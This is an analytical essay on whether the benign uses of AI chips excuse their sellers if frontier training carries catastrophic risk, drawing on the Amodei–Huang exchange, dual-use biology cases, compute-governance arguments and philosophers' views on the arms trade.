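# Selling dual-use goods: whether mostly benign uses excuse the suppliers of AI chips

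## What the "mostly benign uses" defence claims

A dual-use good can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Graphics processing units (GPUs), for example, draw the pictures in video games and help doctors read medical scans, but they also train the most capable AI models, which some people in the AI industry think could one day cause a catastrophe. Companies that sell these chips can answer their critics with the benign-use defence, which is that almost everything customers do with the chips is harmless or useful. Sellers of fertiliser, kitchen knives and encryption software can make the same defence, and for them it often works.

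### Amodei, Huang and the atomic bomb

In January 2026 the US government was moving to let Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sell its H200 processor to China. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was in Davos at the time and called the plan crazy. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying in an interview, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* includes the words "and bragging" at the end of the sentence. A panel discussion, which Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates to 20 January, shows what he meant by bragging. The moderator gave him the administration's argument that selling China the chips would tie it to American suppliers. In the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei replies by imagining a nuclear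 sale that earns Boeing some profit, with Americans congratulating themselves because Boeing made the casings.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, answered a few months later as a guest lecturer in CS 153, a Stanford course on the systems behind AI. "There are a billion people with Nvidia GPUs," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He said he recommends them to his family and his children but recommends atomic bombs to nobody. He called the analogy stupid and said that people who start from it "can't finish the rest of the thoughts." The two men had already quarrelled in public, as Lichtenberg's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (2025) reported the previous summer. Huang has since left Nvidia, which announced his resignation on 12 November 2026, a day after the board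 accepted it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Any maker of such chips can offer the same defence.

The two men were talking about different things. Amodei was worried about one buyer and the pace of AI development. He told the Davos panel that he would like AI to arrive more slowly, and that American companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but not while a rival state builds the same technology at a similar pace. Withholding chips would slow the rival. He also conceded that the case for spreading American hardware around the world would make sense if the product were telecoms equipment, but he thinks AI matters too much for that. He uses the nuclear comparison the same way on his website, alongside the industrial revolution, to show how far AI may reshape politics.

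Huang was talking about the product, across everyone who owns one. On that ground he has a point: nobody can play a game on a warhead or use one to read a scan, and a comparison that hides this is a poor description of a GPU. But a billion harmless owners tell us very little about what one particular buyer will do with a shipment of H200s. (Both men also had money in the answer. Nvidia earns from the sales, Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would get the chips, and to complicate things further Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted.)

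### What a GPU does, and what frontier training is

An ordinary computer's central processor has a handful of fast cores that work through instructions more or less in sequence. A GPU has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. Sozai's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang’s Vision for the Future* describes this parallel processing as Nvidia's core contribution to computing, and it started with games.

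Games need a chip that can do many calculations at once. A 1920 by 1080 screen has about two million pixels, so at sixty frames a second the chip must calculate about 124 million colours every second. Most of those calculations do not depend on one another, so the chip can do them at the same time. The chip also has to position objects. A game stores each corner of a car or a tree as a short list of coordinates, and the chip turns the object by multiplying each list by a small grid of numbers, called a matrix.

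A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, does the same multiplication with much bigger grids. One layer of a network takes in a list of numbers *x* and computes

*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

where *W* is a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, *b* is a list of offsets, and *f* is some simple function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. If the layer has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, *W* holds 100 million weights, and one pass through the layer takes 100 million multiplications. The chip can do these side by side too. Hardware for turning a car on a screen therefore suits a neural network rather well, though no one designed it with that in mind at first. Medical researchers noticed the wider possibilities early. In an interview on Voicenotes, Huang recalls a couple of researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital who put GPUs to work on medical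 imaging, and he counts this among the sources of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs in ordinary languages such as C.

Training sets a model's weights. Developers start with random weights, feed the network a stretch of text and have it predict what comes next. They measure the error, calculate which small change to each weight would have reduced it, make all those changes, and repeat this across an enormous body of text. This stage is called pre-training. In later stages, developers reward the network for solving problems or following instructions. *Frontier training* means all of this for the most capable models, including the research and the many smaller experiments that come first. The *final training run* is the single large computation that produces the released model, and it can occupy many thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model for users is a separate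 activity called inference, which the same chips can also do.

Data centres mostly do this work with *accelerators*, chips designed to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly, such as the H200. Amodei told the Davos panel that the more computing power his company puts into a model, the more capable the model becomes. Because of this link, an argument about AI risk becomes an argument about selling chips.

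People disagree about whether frontier training carries a catastrophic risk. Amodei thinks it does. In the essay discussed in Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026), he warns that AI will "test who we are as a species". At Davos he listed three dangers: highly autonomous systems that people fail to control, bioterrorism by individuals and misuse by states. He also insisted that he is no doomer and that people can deal with all three. Huang disagrees. According to Recall's *Jensen Huang from NVIDIA on the Compute Behind Intelligence* (2026), a machine-made summary of the Stanford lecture, he dismissed the idea of a sudden, all-powerful AI as irresponsible science fiction. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) also covers his frustration with "doomers". Others mainly doubt the timetable.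 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gave even odds that AI matching human abilities across the board would arrive within the decade, and Fortune (2026) reported his view that models built exactly like today's would not get there. Yet he also told the Davos panel that bad actors could turn the technology to harmful ends. The question about the sellers does not depend on who is right, because it is conditional: *if* frontier training carries a catastrophic risk, do the other uses of the chips excuse the companies that sell them?

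### Two meanings of "dual use"

In export law, a dual-use good is one with both civil and military uses. Tom's Hardware uses the term this way when it explains why Washington worries about GPUs. In ethics, the term covers anything people can use for both good and harm. The two meanings overlap, but military use is not the same as harm. An army may use a chip in a justified defence, and a training run that ends in disaster could be entirely civilian, with a private company as the buyer and a chatbot as the intended product.

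So a reply that works for one meaning can fail for the other. Huang told his Stanford audience that the Chinese military will avoid American AI technology, much as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems. This looks doubtful even as a claim about armies, because Tom's Hardware points to public documents showing that Chinese universities with deep ties to the military industry acquired servers with Nvidia's A100 chips. The claim also doesn't address the concern of someone who fears the training itself, whoever does it.

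The ethical literature on dual use grew up largely around biology. When the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid set out the *dual-use dilemma* in 2007, they had in mind well-meaning researchers whose results other people might misuse. Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), offers a four-part definition. A scientist must decide whether to produce or spread some output, either knowledge or "a physical technology". The output has good and bad uses, and the scientist cannot wholly remove the risk of the bad ones without making the good ones less likely. This creates a trade-off, and the trade-off makes it unclear what the right choice is.

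Douglas then broadens this into what he calls the dual-use *problem*. The person choosing need not be a scientist, there may be more than two options, and other moral reasons, such as a promise or freedom of speech, may bear on the choice. A chip company fits this broader version because it can sell to everyone, to no one, or only to some buyers, and it can also sell weaker chips or attach conditions to sales. Douglas is tempted to say that people in this position should look for a third option before accepting either of the original two, but he warns that having more options does not always resolve the dilemma.

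If a chip company could block the dangerous uses without hindering the harmless ones, it would have failed to take a precaution rather than faced a dilemma in Douglas's sense. And because a dilemma, by that definition, leaves it uncertain what is right, someone who says "GPUs are dual-use" has described the difficulty but not yet given a reason to sell them.

### The defence in five premises

Huang's reply was only a few sentences in a lecture, and it would be unfair to treat it as a full argument. But an argument that a chip's harmless uses make its seller innocent needs something like the following.

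1. **The product is not made to harm.** A bomb's designers want it to destroy things. A GPU's designers want it to multiply matrices.
2. **Most uses are benign.** This is the point of the billion owners, and of the games and medical imaging that Huang also mentioned at Stanford, according to Recall.
3. **The benefits outweigh the risk.** What the chips contribute to medicine, science, business and entertainment is worth more than the danger they add.
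4. **The seller does not intend the harm.** Nvidia wants customers and revenue. If some buyer causes a disaster, that is no part of the company's plan.
5. **The seller cannot separate the uses.** Huang's complaint, in Recall's summary, about depriving countries of "general-purpose computing" suggests this thought: to refuse the dangerous use is to refuse all the others.

People tend to treat these claims as one, but they need different evidence. A product's purpose is a matter of design, and even here the record is mixed. According to Stanford Online's description of Huang's lecture, reproduced in Video Highlight's *Jensen Huang from NVIDIA on the Compute Behind Intelligence*, he explained the architecture of Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H200, by reference to pre-training. A chip designed for pre-training is still not designed for harm, but its purpose is quite different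 from running video games.

Whether most uses are benign depends on what one counts. A count of a billion owners gives a teenager with one gaming card the same weight as a laboratory with a hundred thousand accelerators, whereas a count by revenue or computing capacity would give the laboratory far more. Someone could also accept every number Huang gives and still think the sales wrong, because a rare use can do more damage than all the common ones do good.

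A seller can intend no harm while knowing that harm is likely. Whether a company can supply the benign uses without also supplying the harmful ones depends partly on engineering and partly on how much it can find out about its customers.

### Excuse, justification and lesser blame

Suppose a driver goes through a red light. If she was rushing a dying passenger to hospital and the crossing was clear, she has a *justification*, which means she acted rightly, all things considered. If her brakes failed without warning, she has an *excuse*, which means that what happened was bad but we do not blame her for it. If she was looking at her phone, she has neither, though she is less to blame than someone who drove at a pedestrian on purpose.

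People can use the benign-use defence to argue for any of the three, and its usual wording doesn't make clear which they mean. The most ambitious version is the justification that selling the chips is right because the good they do exceeds the danger, and no available way of selling them would keep the good and remove the danger. Many philosophers would add that the seller must not intend the harm. The number of benign uses matters to this justification only as an input to weighing the good against the danger.

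In a more modest version of the defence, the seller claims ignorance, arguing that most people who buy the product do nothing wrong with it, so there was no reason to suspect this buyer. The proportion of harmless buyers matters a great deal here, and the argument can be a good one for a shop selling graphics cards over the counter. It is a genuine excuse, but like other excuses from ignorance, it no longer applies once the seller learns what the buyer is doing. A company that negotiates a sale of thousands of accelerators with an AI developer will have trouble claiming that it mistook the customer for an ordinary consumer.

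A chip company that says "we can't control what people do with our chips" is not excused by inability, as a driver whose brakes fail would be, because it can always choose not to sell. It can argue only that refusing would mean giving up too much, which again requires weighing benefits against risk.

Taken alone, the pleas about design and intention give the seller a weaker defence than either of these. They show that the company is unlike someone who builds a weapon for a murderer and hopes he uses it. This counts in the company's favour, and it may be all that Huang's remark establishes. But a seller can be better than an arms dealer and still do wrong, and philosophers disagree about how bad arms dealing is.

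The three conclusions also differ in what they imply the company should do afterwards. If its sales are justified, Nvidia may go on selling as before for as long as the benefits outweigh the risks. An excuse from ignorance covers the chips already sold, but does not permit the company to sell more to the same buyer once the facts are known. If the company is merely less to blame, it is still doing something wrong and ought to stop.

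## How selling goods differs from publishing knowledge

Imperiale and Casadevall, in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015), trace the phrase "dual use dilemma" to a 2004 report on biotechnology by the US National Research Council. A biologist who publishes a result and a company that ships AI chips both provide something useful that someone may use to do harm. But most of the differences between the two cases make it harder for the company to excuse itself.

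### The mousepox paper

Around the turn of the century, Australian researchers wanted to control mice by making them infertile. They added IL-4, a gene that affects the immune system, to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed the mice instead, including naturally resistant and vaccinated ones. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the same change might produce a smallpox virus that gets past the human vaccine.

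The researchers could publish the result with its methods or keep it to themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, they consulted two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress it. The Australian government did not object either. The *Journal of Virology*, which had printed similar papers in 1996 and 1998, published this one in February 2001. Ronald Jackson, one of the researchers, later told Selgelid and Weir that hardly anyone had paid attention to one of the earlier papers.

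The researchers pointed out that much of the information was already public. One of them said in *Killer virus*, a press report from the time, that they also wanted to warn people. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts the Australian government's worry that another group might add such a gene to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Critics replied that nobody should publish hints on how to improve smallpox. Both sides have serious arguments, but the researchers' case depends heavily on the fact that they were publishing knowledge.

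### Copies and chips

Once someone has downloaded a paper, anyone can copy it and pass it on at almost no cost, even if the journal later takes it down. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast this "copy problem" with chips. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, and while one user is using that capacity, nobody else can.

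The benign-use defence is stronger for publishing knowledge than for selling chips. A virologist cannot inform the vaccine laboratories without also informing anyone else who reads the journal, so the good readers are a reason to publish even though bad readers will come along with them. A chip supplier, however, can sell to one customer and refuse another. A thousand accelerators in a hospital's data centre do not help a company that is training a frontier model somewhere else, and if Nvidia refused to supply that company, the hospital would still get its scans. The billion harmless owners are therefore a reason to sell to those owners, but not to the company training the frontier model.

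(There is a link through money, since large orders from AI developers help to pay for chip designs that other customers later enjoy. But then the defence has become a claim about how to fund chip research, and the company would have to show that it could not fund the research in some safer way.)

The defence that the information was already public is also weaker when applied to goods. A chip company's version is "if we don't sell, someone else will", which is sometimes true. But Sastry and colleagues reported in early 2024 that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, that TSMC alone manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and that the industry could not quickly increase supply. Their figure for Nvidia excludes custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Still, a buyer refused by the leading supplier may have to wait, pay more or make do with less, whereas readers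 can often find much the same information in another journal.

### Decisions that come round again

In 2011, two teams reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans in flu research. The journals consulted a US advisory board on biosecurity, which voted unanimously that December against publishing the papers in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and the full papers came out in June, after which another reversal by the board would have had no effect.

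Someone who publishes has to decide once, and early, when people know least about how others will use the result. Lewis and colleagues add that a late attempt at secrecy can make things worse, because would-be attackers learn from the fuss which findings to look at.

A chip company makes a new decision with every order. If the evidence about frontier training gets worse in the spring, the company can refuse to ship in the summer, and the only chips it can't withhold are those it has already delivered. So a seller must keep checking whether its reasons for the first sale still justify the next one, a duty that an author mostly lacks.

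Chips keep working after delivery, which limits the seller's influence over them, but the seller keeps some because customers want repairs and support. Nvidia relies on this influence when it discusses smuggling. It told AP, in *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), that it gives no service or support to systems that reach China unlawfully.

### Readers and customers

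How dangerous a paper is depends on who reads it, which the author doesn't know. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same biological information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in those of a terrorist who lacks the equipment to use it. Even a careful editor can only guess who all the readers will be, and must either publish the paper for everyone or not publish it at all.

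A company that sells accelerators by the thousand has a contract with a named customer and a delivery address, so it can screen its customers in a way that no journal can screen its readers. Screening won't always reveal how customers use the chips, but the company can less easily claim that it had no way to ask. A company that sells gaming cards through shops is in a position much closer to a journal editor's.

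Misuse in biology usually requires someone to turn a thing away from its purpose. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) quotes Jonathan Tucker, an arms-control specialist, who wrote that people "reinterpret the purpose" of a technology when it passes from civil to military use. One of Tucker's case studies is Amiton, an insecticide that became the basis of a military nerve agent only after people in government and industry set about converting it. Its inventors could say that they had not made it for that purpose. A developer that trains a frontier model on data-centre accelerators, however, is using them for one of the purposes for which their makers sell them, so the makers can hardly say that they did not foresee it.

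### What makes a technology governable

Tucker tried to work out in general which dual-use technologies people can control. His edited book *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012) has two lists of criteria, which Michael Moodie sets out in a review for the Arms Control Association, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. The risk of misuse depends on

- how easily people can get the technology,
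- how easily they can misuse it,
- how much harm they could do, and
- how soon they could do it.

Whether anyone can govern the technology depends on

- whether it consists mainly of hardware or of information,
- how mature it is,
- how many scientific disciplines it combines,
- how fast it is advancing, and
- how far it has spread between countries.

Tucker's contributors rated 14 current technologies high, medium or low on these points. The only one rated high on both risk and governability was a manufactured good, the chemical microprocessing device, which is a miniature reactor for making chemicals.

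Hardware is not always easy to control. Sprinkle (2013), reviewing *Innovation, Dual use, and Security*, notes that someone could use these devices to make a chemical weapon in a very small space, leaving nothing for remote sensors to detect. He also reports contributor Alexander Kelle's objection that DNA is both a physical thing and a store of information, so the first criterion does not always classify things clearly.

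Accelerators do well on that first criterion and badly on some others, since the technology advances fast and customers all over the world use it. The size of the operation helps most. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is unusually easy to govern because of four properties. It is *detectable*, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. At 10.2 kilowatts for each system of eight chips, the cluster of 20,000 H100 chips they mention draws 20,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 = 25,500 kilowatts, or about 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. It is *quantifiable*, because people can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, only a few companies occupy key points in the *supply chain*. Sastry and colleagues rate the ingredients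 of AI, and the finished model, as follows.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, as Tucker's were, and another group of experts might rate some boxes differently. The contrast between the first row and the rest would probably remain.

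Tucker complained that risk assessment in biology and chemistry was too "artifact-centric". It focused on materials and equipment, while misuse depended increasingly on know-how and less on specialised equipment. This is a weaker argument against controlling AI chips, because frontier training still depends heavily on specialised equipment, even though developers also need skilled people and good algorithms.

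### Smugglers, landlords and stolen models

In practice, some chips reach buyers they were not meant for. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a senior vice president of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, and two other men with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to AP, the indictment describes a Southeast Asian company that ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, at least $510 million worth of which ended up in China, and the FBI says the men set out fake equipment to pass audits. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar pattern in other cases, where front companies bought the hardware legally and brokers then diverted it.

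A seller whom a customer deceives in this way has a proper excuse for that sale, but a weaker one for the next sale through the same sort of middleman in the same region, now that the indictments are public. Nvidia's spokesman said that the company's controls track all transactions, even resales of older chips, according to Maruccia in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. If that is right, ignorance is not much of a defence, and if it is an exaggeration, the company should not be reassuring people with it. Even the smuggling cases show how chips differ from papers, because missing chips can be counted and valued, while nobody could draw up such an account for the readers of the mousepox paper. Prosecutors could put a dollar figure on what went missing, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions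 an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

Renting is a bigger difficulty. Most people who use AI chips rent them from a cloud company, so the chip maker knows its customer but not its customer's customers. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal what is running inside. To find out, the owners would have to monitor their users, which would reduce those users' privacy. Training could also become harder to spot if developers learn to spread it over many sites. Renting moves some of the responsibility from the maker to the cloud company, because the cloud company can quickly cut off a user and the maker can't, but the maker still has to decide which cloud companies to supply.

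Model weights fall somewhere between a chip and a paper. They are a file, so anyone who has them can copy them, and running a copy takes relatively little computing power. But a developer can keep the file on its own machines and sell only access to the model, which is why Sastry and colleagues rate a trained model "medium" for excludability. Once the developer posts the weights online or a thief takes them, they are about as hard to recall as a published article.

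A chip company can easily count its chips and refuse to sell them, but the AI model a customer makes with them may not be as easy to count or withhold. If the danger lies in the finished model, the chip sale is one of the last points at which anyone can prevent harm by withholding a physical object, so the company has more reason to be careful before it sells.

### Free inquiry and free trade

Another defence for scientists, perhaps their best, is that restricting what they publish interferes with free inquiry, which many countries protect. Lewis and colleagues cite Germany's constitution and a 1985 US directive that leaves fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. The Dutch government tried to apply export controls to the bird flu work, but critics consider such controls the wrong tool for biology. Editors also lean against restricting publication. In a survey that David Resnik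 describes in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, fewer than 8% of the 155 biomedical journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers.

Secrecy can also hinder people working on defenses. In 2013 researchers who believed they had found a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not stop withheld its genetic sequence. Few laboratories could then work on a treatment, and when other laboratories eventually examined the bacteria, their results contradicted the original claims. Refusing to sell chips to a frontier developer doesn't hinder safety researchers in this way, because they can buy or rent their own.

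Refusing a sale restricts trade. This harms the seller, the buyer and people who would have liked the buyer's products, and those harms belong in any weighing of benefits against risk. But it doesn't stop anyone from speaking or publishing. I can be free to write about smallpox without being allowed a sample, and a frontier developer can be free to inquire without being allowed a hundred thousand accelerators, though it might object that training is research. University researchers with modest needs have a better complaint, which is one reason to follow Sastry and colleagues in leaving small-scale computing unrestricted.

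These differences don't make every manufacturer more blameworthy than every scientist. A knife maker can count its knives and stop selling them, but, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis say, it would be very strange to hold it responsible for stabbings. It sells to strangers, and no single knife can do large-scale damage. A company that supplies frontier AI developers knows who they are, and *if* their training carries a catastrophic risk, the damage could be enormous. Such a company has less excuse than the mousepox researchers had. It can also refuse more easily, because nobody would accuse it of censorship for turning down an order.

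## Weapons, general-purpose goods and the arms-dealer charge

Amodei's nuclear comparison treats chip companies as a kind of arms dealer, and Huang replied that a GPU is nothing like a bomb. Someone who calls a company an arms dealer is usually accusing it of four things: it sells a product designed to hurt people, the product is working properly when it hurts someone, the company knows who its customers are and roughly what they will do, and it profits from the harm.

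A GPU seller can deny the accusation about design at once, because nobody designs a GPU to hurt people. It can mostly deny that harm is the product working properly, too. If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, the chips that trained it would probably have done all their sums correctly, so in one sense they would have worked perfectly. But a rifle that kills more reliably is a better rifle, whereas engineers judge a chip by how fast and cheaply it calculates. (This denial is a little weaker, because a chip that calculates faster is also better for frontier training, with whatever risks that brings.)

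A product's design doesn't answer the accusations about knowledge and profit. A supplier of large data centres may know more about its buyers than someone selling pistols at a gun show. A chip company would probably lose heavily in a catastrophe, while an arms dealer may profit from a war. But the chip company still earns money from the training that carries the risk, and many arms dealers are in a similar position. For example, a firm that sells air-defence missiles to a peaceful country is paid whether or not anyone attacks.

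### Forge on what things are for

John Forge, a philosopher at Sydney University, has argued for years that nobody should do weapons research, and his argument depends on what weapons are for. In Galliott and Forge's *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), he and the military ethicist Jai Galliott discuss his three kinds of purpose:

- The *primary* purpose of an artefact is what its designer designs it to do. For an assault rifle, that is to kill or injure people.
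- A *derivative* purpose depends on the primary one. A soldier can stop a fight by pointing a rifle, but only because rifles kill.
- A *secondary* purpose is a lucky accident. Someone could put a long-stemmed flower in the barrel to cheer up a barrack room.

Forge always holds designers responsible for the primary purpose of what they design, so a weapons designer is responsible for providing a means to kill. But he doesn't hold the designer responsible for every death. Paul Mauser designed a carbine in 1898 that German death squads used more than forty years later to murder civilians in the Soviet Union, and Forge does not blame Mauser for those murders.

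Galliott objected that cars kill people as well, so the argument would condemn nearly all technology. Forge replied that if a terrorist drives a truck into a crowd, the truck's designer is not responsible, because trucks are for hauling goods and ramming people is at most a secondary purpose. He claims that weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill.

This reply fits a chip company's case badly. The terrorist uses the truck for something its designers never had in mind, whereas chip makers sell accelerators partly for frontier training. On Forge's scheme, that training looks like at least a derivative purpose of the chip, and perhaps a primary one. The chip is still not a weapon, since training a model is not in itself a way of hurting anyone, but its designers can't disclaim responsibility for the training as a use they never intended.

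### His case against weapons work

The case starts from the principle that it is wrong to harm people without justification. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Forge adds what he calls the means principle, that it is also wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm unless the harm is justified. In the debate with Galliott, he says that harm can be justified only if it prevents at least as much harm as it causes.

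A weapons designer can never be confident of meeting that condition, because designs last and other people copy them. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle to protect his country, and in old age he was distressed to see people use it to kill civilians. Calling a weapon defensive does not help, because an aggressor also needs defences against the victim's counter-attack. Weapons deployed as deterrents can also later be used to fight wars. Forge gives the example of the American cruise missiles that faced the Warsaw Pact during the Cold War, which the United States later rearmed and used in the Gulf Wars.

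Forge's position seems to have hardened. His *The Morality of weapons research* (2004) allowed exceptions where there was "a strong assurance" that people would use the results only as a just means in a just cause. By 2021 he was saying that a moral person would not do weapons research at all.

But this is mainly an argument against *designing* weapons, and Forge is softer on people who supply them. He thinks the Soviet factories that made T-34 tanks to fight Germany were clearly justified, even though Soviet forces later used tanks of the same design to put down the risings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. A supplier can know which war its tanks are going to, while a designer can't know about every war in which somebody will build them. So even Forge, who wants to ban all weapons research, accepts that a supplier can justify a particular delivery by pointing to the buyer and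 the circumstances.

### When selling arms is right

The political philosopher James Christensen, in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, goes further and defends part of the arms trade. He argues that everyone has a right not to be killed, tortured or assaulted, and that states have a duty to protect that right for their citizens. They need weapons to do so, because worldwide disarmament is not a realistic prospect, and some states might cheat even if it were agreed. Some countries cannot make enough weapons, or good enough ones, so they have to import them, and someone must be free to sell to them. He adds that a country that could make its own weapons may still buy them abroad if foreigners make them more efficiently.

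The same right also limits the trade. Christensen argues that nobody should sell landmines or nerve gas, because these threaten people who are not legitimate targets, sometimes far from the battlefield or long after the war. A state that arms a regime which kills and tortures its own citizens becomes complicit in those crimes.

Governments sometimes answer that an unpleasant ally helps protect their own people from terrorists. Christensen replies that they would have to show that the sale makes their people safer and that no acceptable alternative would do as well. Even then, people have a right to adequate security, not the greatest possible security. A mother who has locked the doors and fitted an alarm in a safe neighbourhood does not owe her child a hired guard as well. A chip company that defends a risky sale by its benefits should similarly be asked whether the benefits will arrive,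 whether anyone has a strong claim to them, and whether people could get them in a safer way.

Forge and Christensen disagree most about whether it can be wrong to stand aside. Forge says failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy. Galliott thinks this is unrealistic, since a scrupulous designer who withdraws may leave the work to a less scrupulous one. Christensen's view that standing aside can be wrong seems more plausible, at least for sales. If nobody may sell weapons, a small country that cannot make them has little protection against a large one that can.

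If Christensen is right, some arms dealers do nothing wrong. A firm that sells anti-aircraft guns to a decent country under attack may have a better case than one that sells harmless-looking goods to a reckless buyer. This makes it harder for a company to defend itself by saying that it doesn't sell weapons.

### Rifles that nobody fires

A worse problem with the benign-use defence is that if a seller is innocent whenever most uses of its product are harmless, then a great many arms dealers are innocent, including some that almost nobody would want to excuse. Most of the rifles that armies buy are probably never fired at anyone. Soldiers carry them on parade and shoot at targets with them. States have built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and used two in war, keeping the rest in the hope of deterring an attack.

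Suppose a dealer sells 10,000 rifles, 9,900 to an army that never goes to war and 100 to a militia that is planning a massacre. The benign share is 99%, and it rises to 99.9% if the dealer sells another 90,000 rifles to peaceful armies. The extra sales do nothing to excuse the sale to the militia. A chip company therefore can't rely on the benign share alone, because the same reasoning would excuse this dealer.

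Deterrence is a use, even when the rifle stays in a rack, and it is what many buyers are paying for. In Forge's scheme, it is a derivative purpose. This answers the objection that a racked rifle is not in use and so shouldn't count as a benign use.

A better reply is that the harmless uses of a weapon depend on its power to harm. A warhead that couldn't explode would deter nobody who knew about it, whereas a graphics card would be just as good for games if no one had ever trained a neural network. This difference is real, and it explains why people feel uneasy about even a well-behaved army's rifles. But a seller who gives this reply is appealing to what the goods are for, and the reply would be the same whether the benign share was 99% or 60%.

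Forge himself takes an even harsher view of harmless uses. In "Responsible Dual Use", his chapter in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, he imagines a scientist working on the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel, which disposes of dangerous waste but can also produce material for bombs. Forge says she should justify the project as if the bad use were its main purpose, and then offer the good use as a reason not to abandon it. In his view, only good uses that prevent harm count, such as getting rid of the waste. A use that is merely pleasant or convenient is neutral and carries no weight.

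For GPUs, this rule would count the benefits of hospital scans and ignore those of video games. Under it, a warhead that prevented a war would oddly be easier to justify than chips that entertained a million gamers. The rule is probably too strict, since most of us think people may drive to the beach even though driving for pleasure kills some bystanders every year. But even people who reject Forge's rule can agree that entertainment is a weak reason to expose others to a risk of death, and that it becomes weaker as more people are at risk.

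### What design purpose contributes

What a product is designed for makes some difference, even if the benign share of its uses doesn't separate chip companies from arms dealers and some arms dealers are innocent anyway. When we know little else about a buyer, we start by guessing what they will do from what the product is for. A seller therefore needs a good reason to fill a stranger's order for a crate of hand grenades, but would need a good reason to refuse the same stranger a crate of graphics cards.

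So what a good was designed for determines who has the burden of proof. A weapons seller has to show that this buyer will use the weapons justly, which is roughly the strong assurance that Forge asked for in 2004. When the good is general-purpose, the critic has to show that something is wrong with the sale. Either presumption can give way to evidence. *Arming the Outlaws* (Christensen 2019), for example, discusses the argument that a general presumption against arming outlaw states can sometimes give way because even they may have real enemies to fend off.

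A presumption based on purpose matters less as the seller learns more about the buyer. Forge (2010), in *A note on the definition of “dual use”*, suggests that whether we call something dual-use should depend on whether people are actually able and willing to put it to bad ends, not on the mere possibility. This test would spare the makers of most ordinary goods, even though almost anything could hurt someone in theory. It offers less protection to a company that supplies frontier developers, who are plainly able to do frontier training and say openly that they intend to. If that training carries a catastrophic risk, the risky use is much more than a possibility.

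A seller also can't keep the presumption by deliberately staying ignorant. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that the makers of civilian AI systems bear some responsibility for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, such as use in war, whatever they intended. They consider the objection that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for what people do with hammers. They reply that AI can strengthen almost every other technology, and that everyone in the industry knows armed groups will want it. They also think developers can reduce their responsibility by taking precautions such as testing what their systems could do in a conflict and monitoring how people use them.

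Their argument is about software and war, so it doesn't automatically transfer to chips and training. A chip is a step further from any eventual harm than the finished AI system, but it is easy to foresee that the chip will be used for training.

### Chlorine

Diplomats faced a similar problem when they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chlorine was a weapon in the First World War, but it is also an ordinary industrial chemical, and the world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year. Banning it would have been absurd, but the treaty would have had an obvious gap if it had ignored chlorine altogether.

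They solved this with the *general purpose criterion*. As The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains, the treaty restricts what people may do with toxic chemicals and does not ban the chemicals as such. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it passes two tests:

1. Whoever has it must intend it for a permitted purpose. There are four: peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military purposes that don't rely on the chemical's toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.
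2. The type and quantity of the chemical must be consistent with that purpose.

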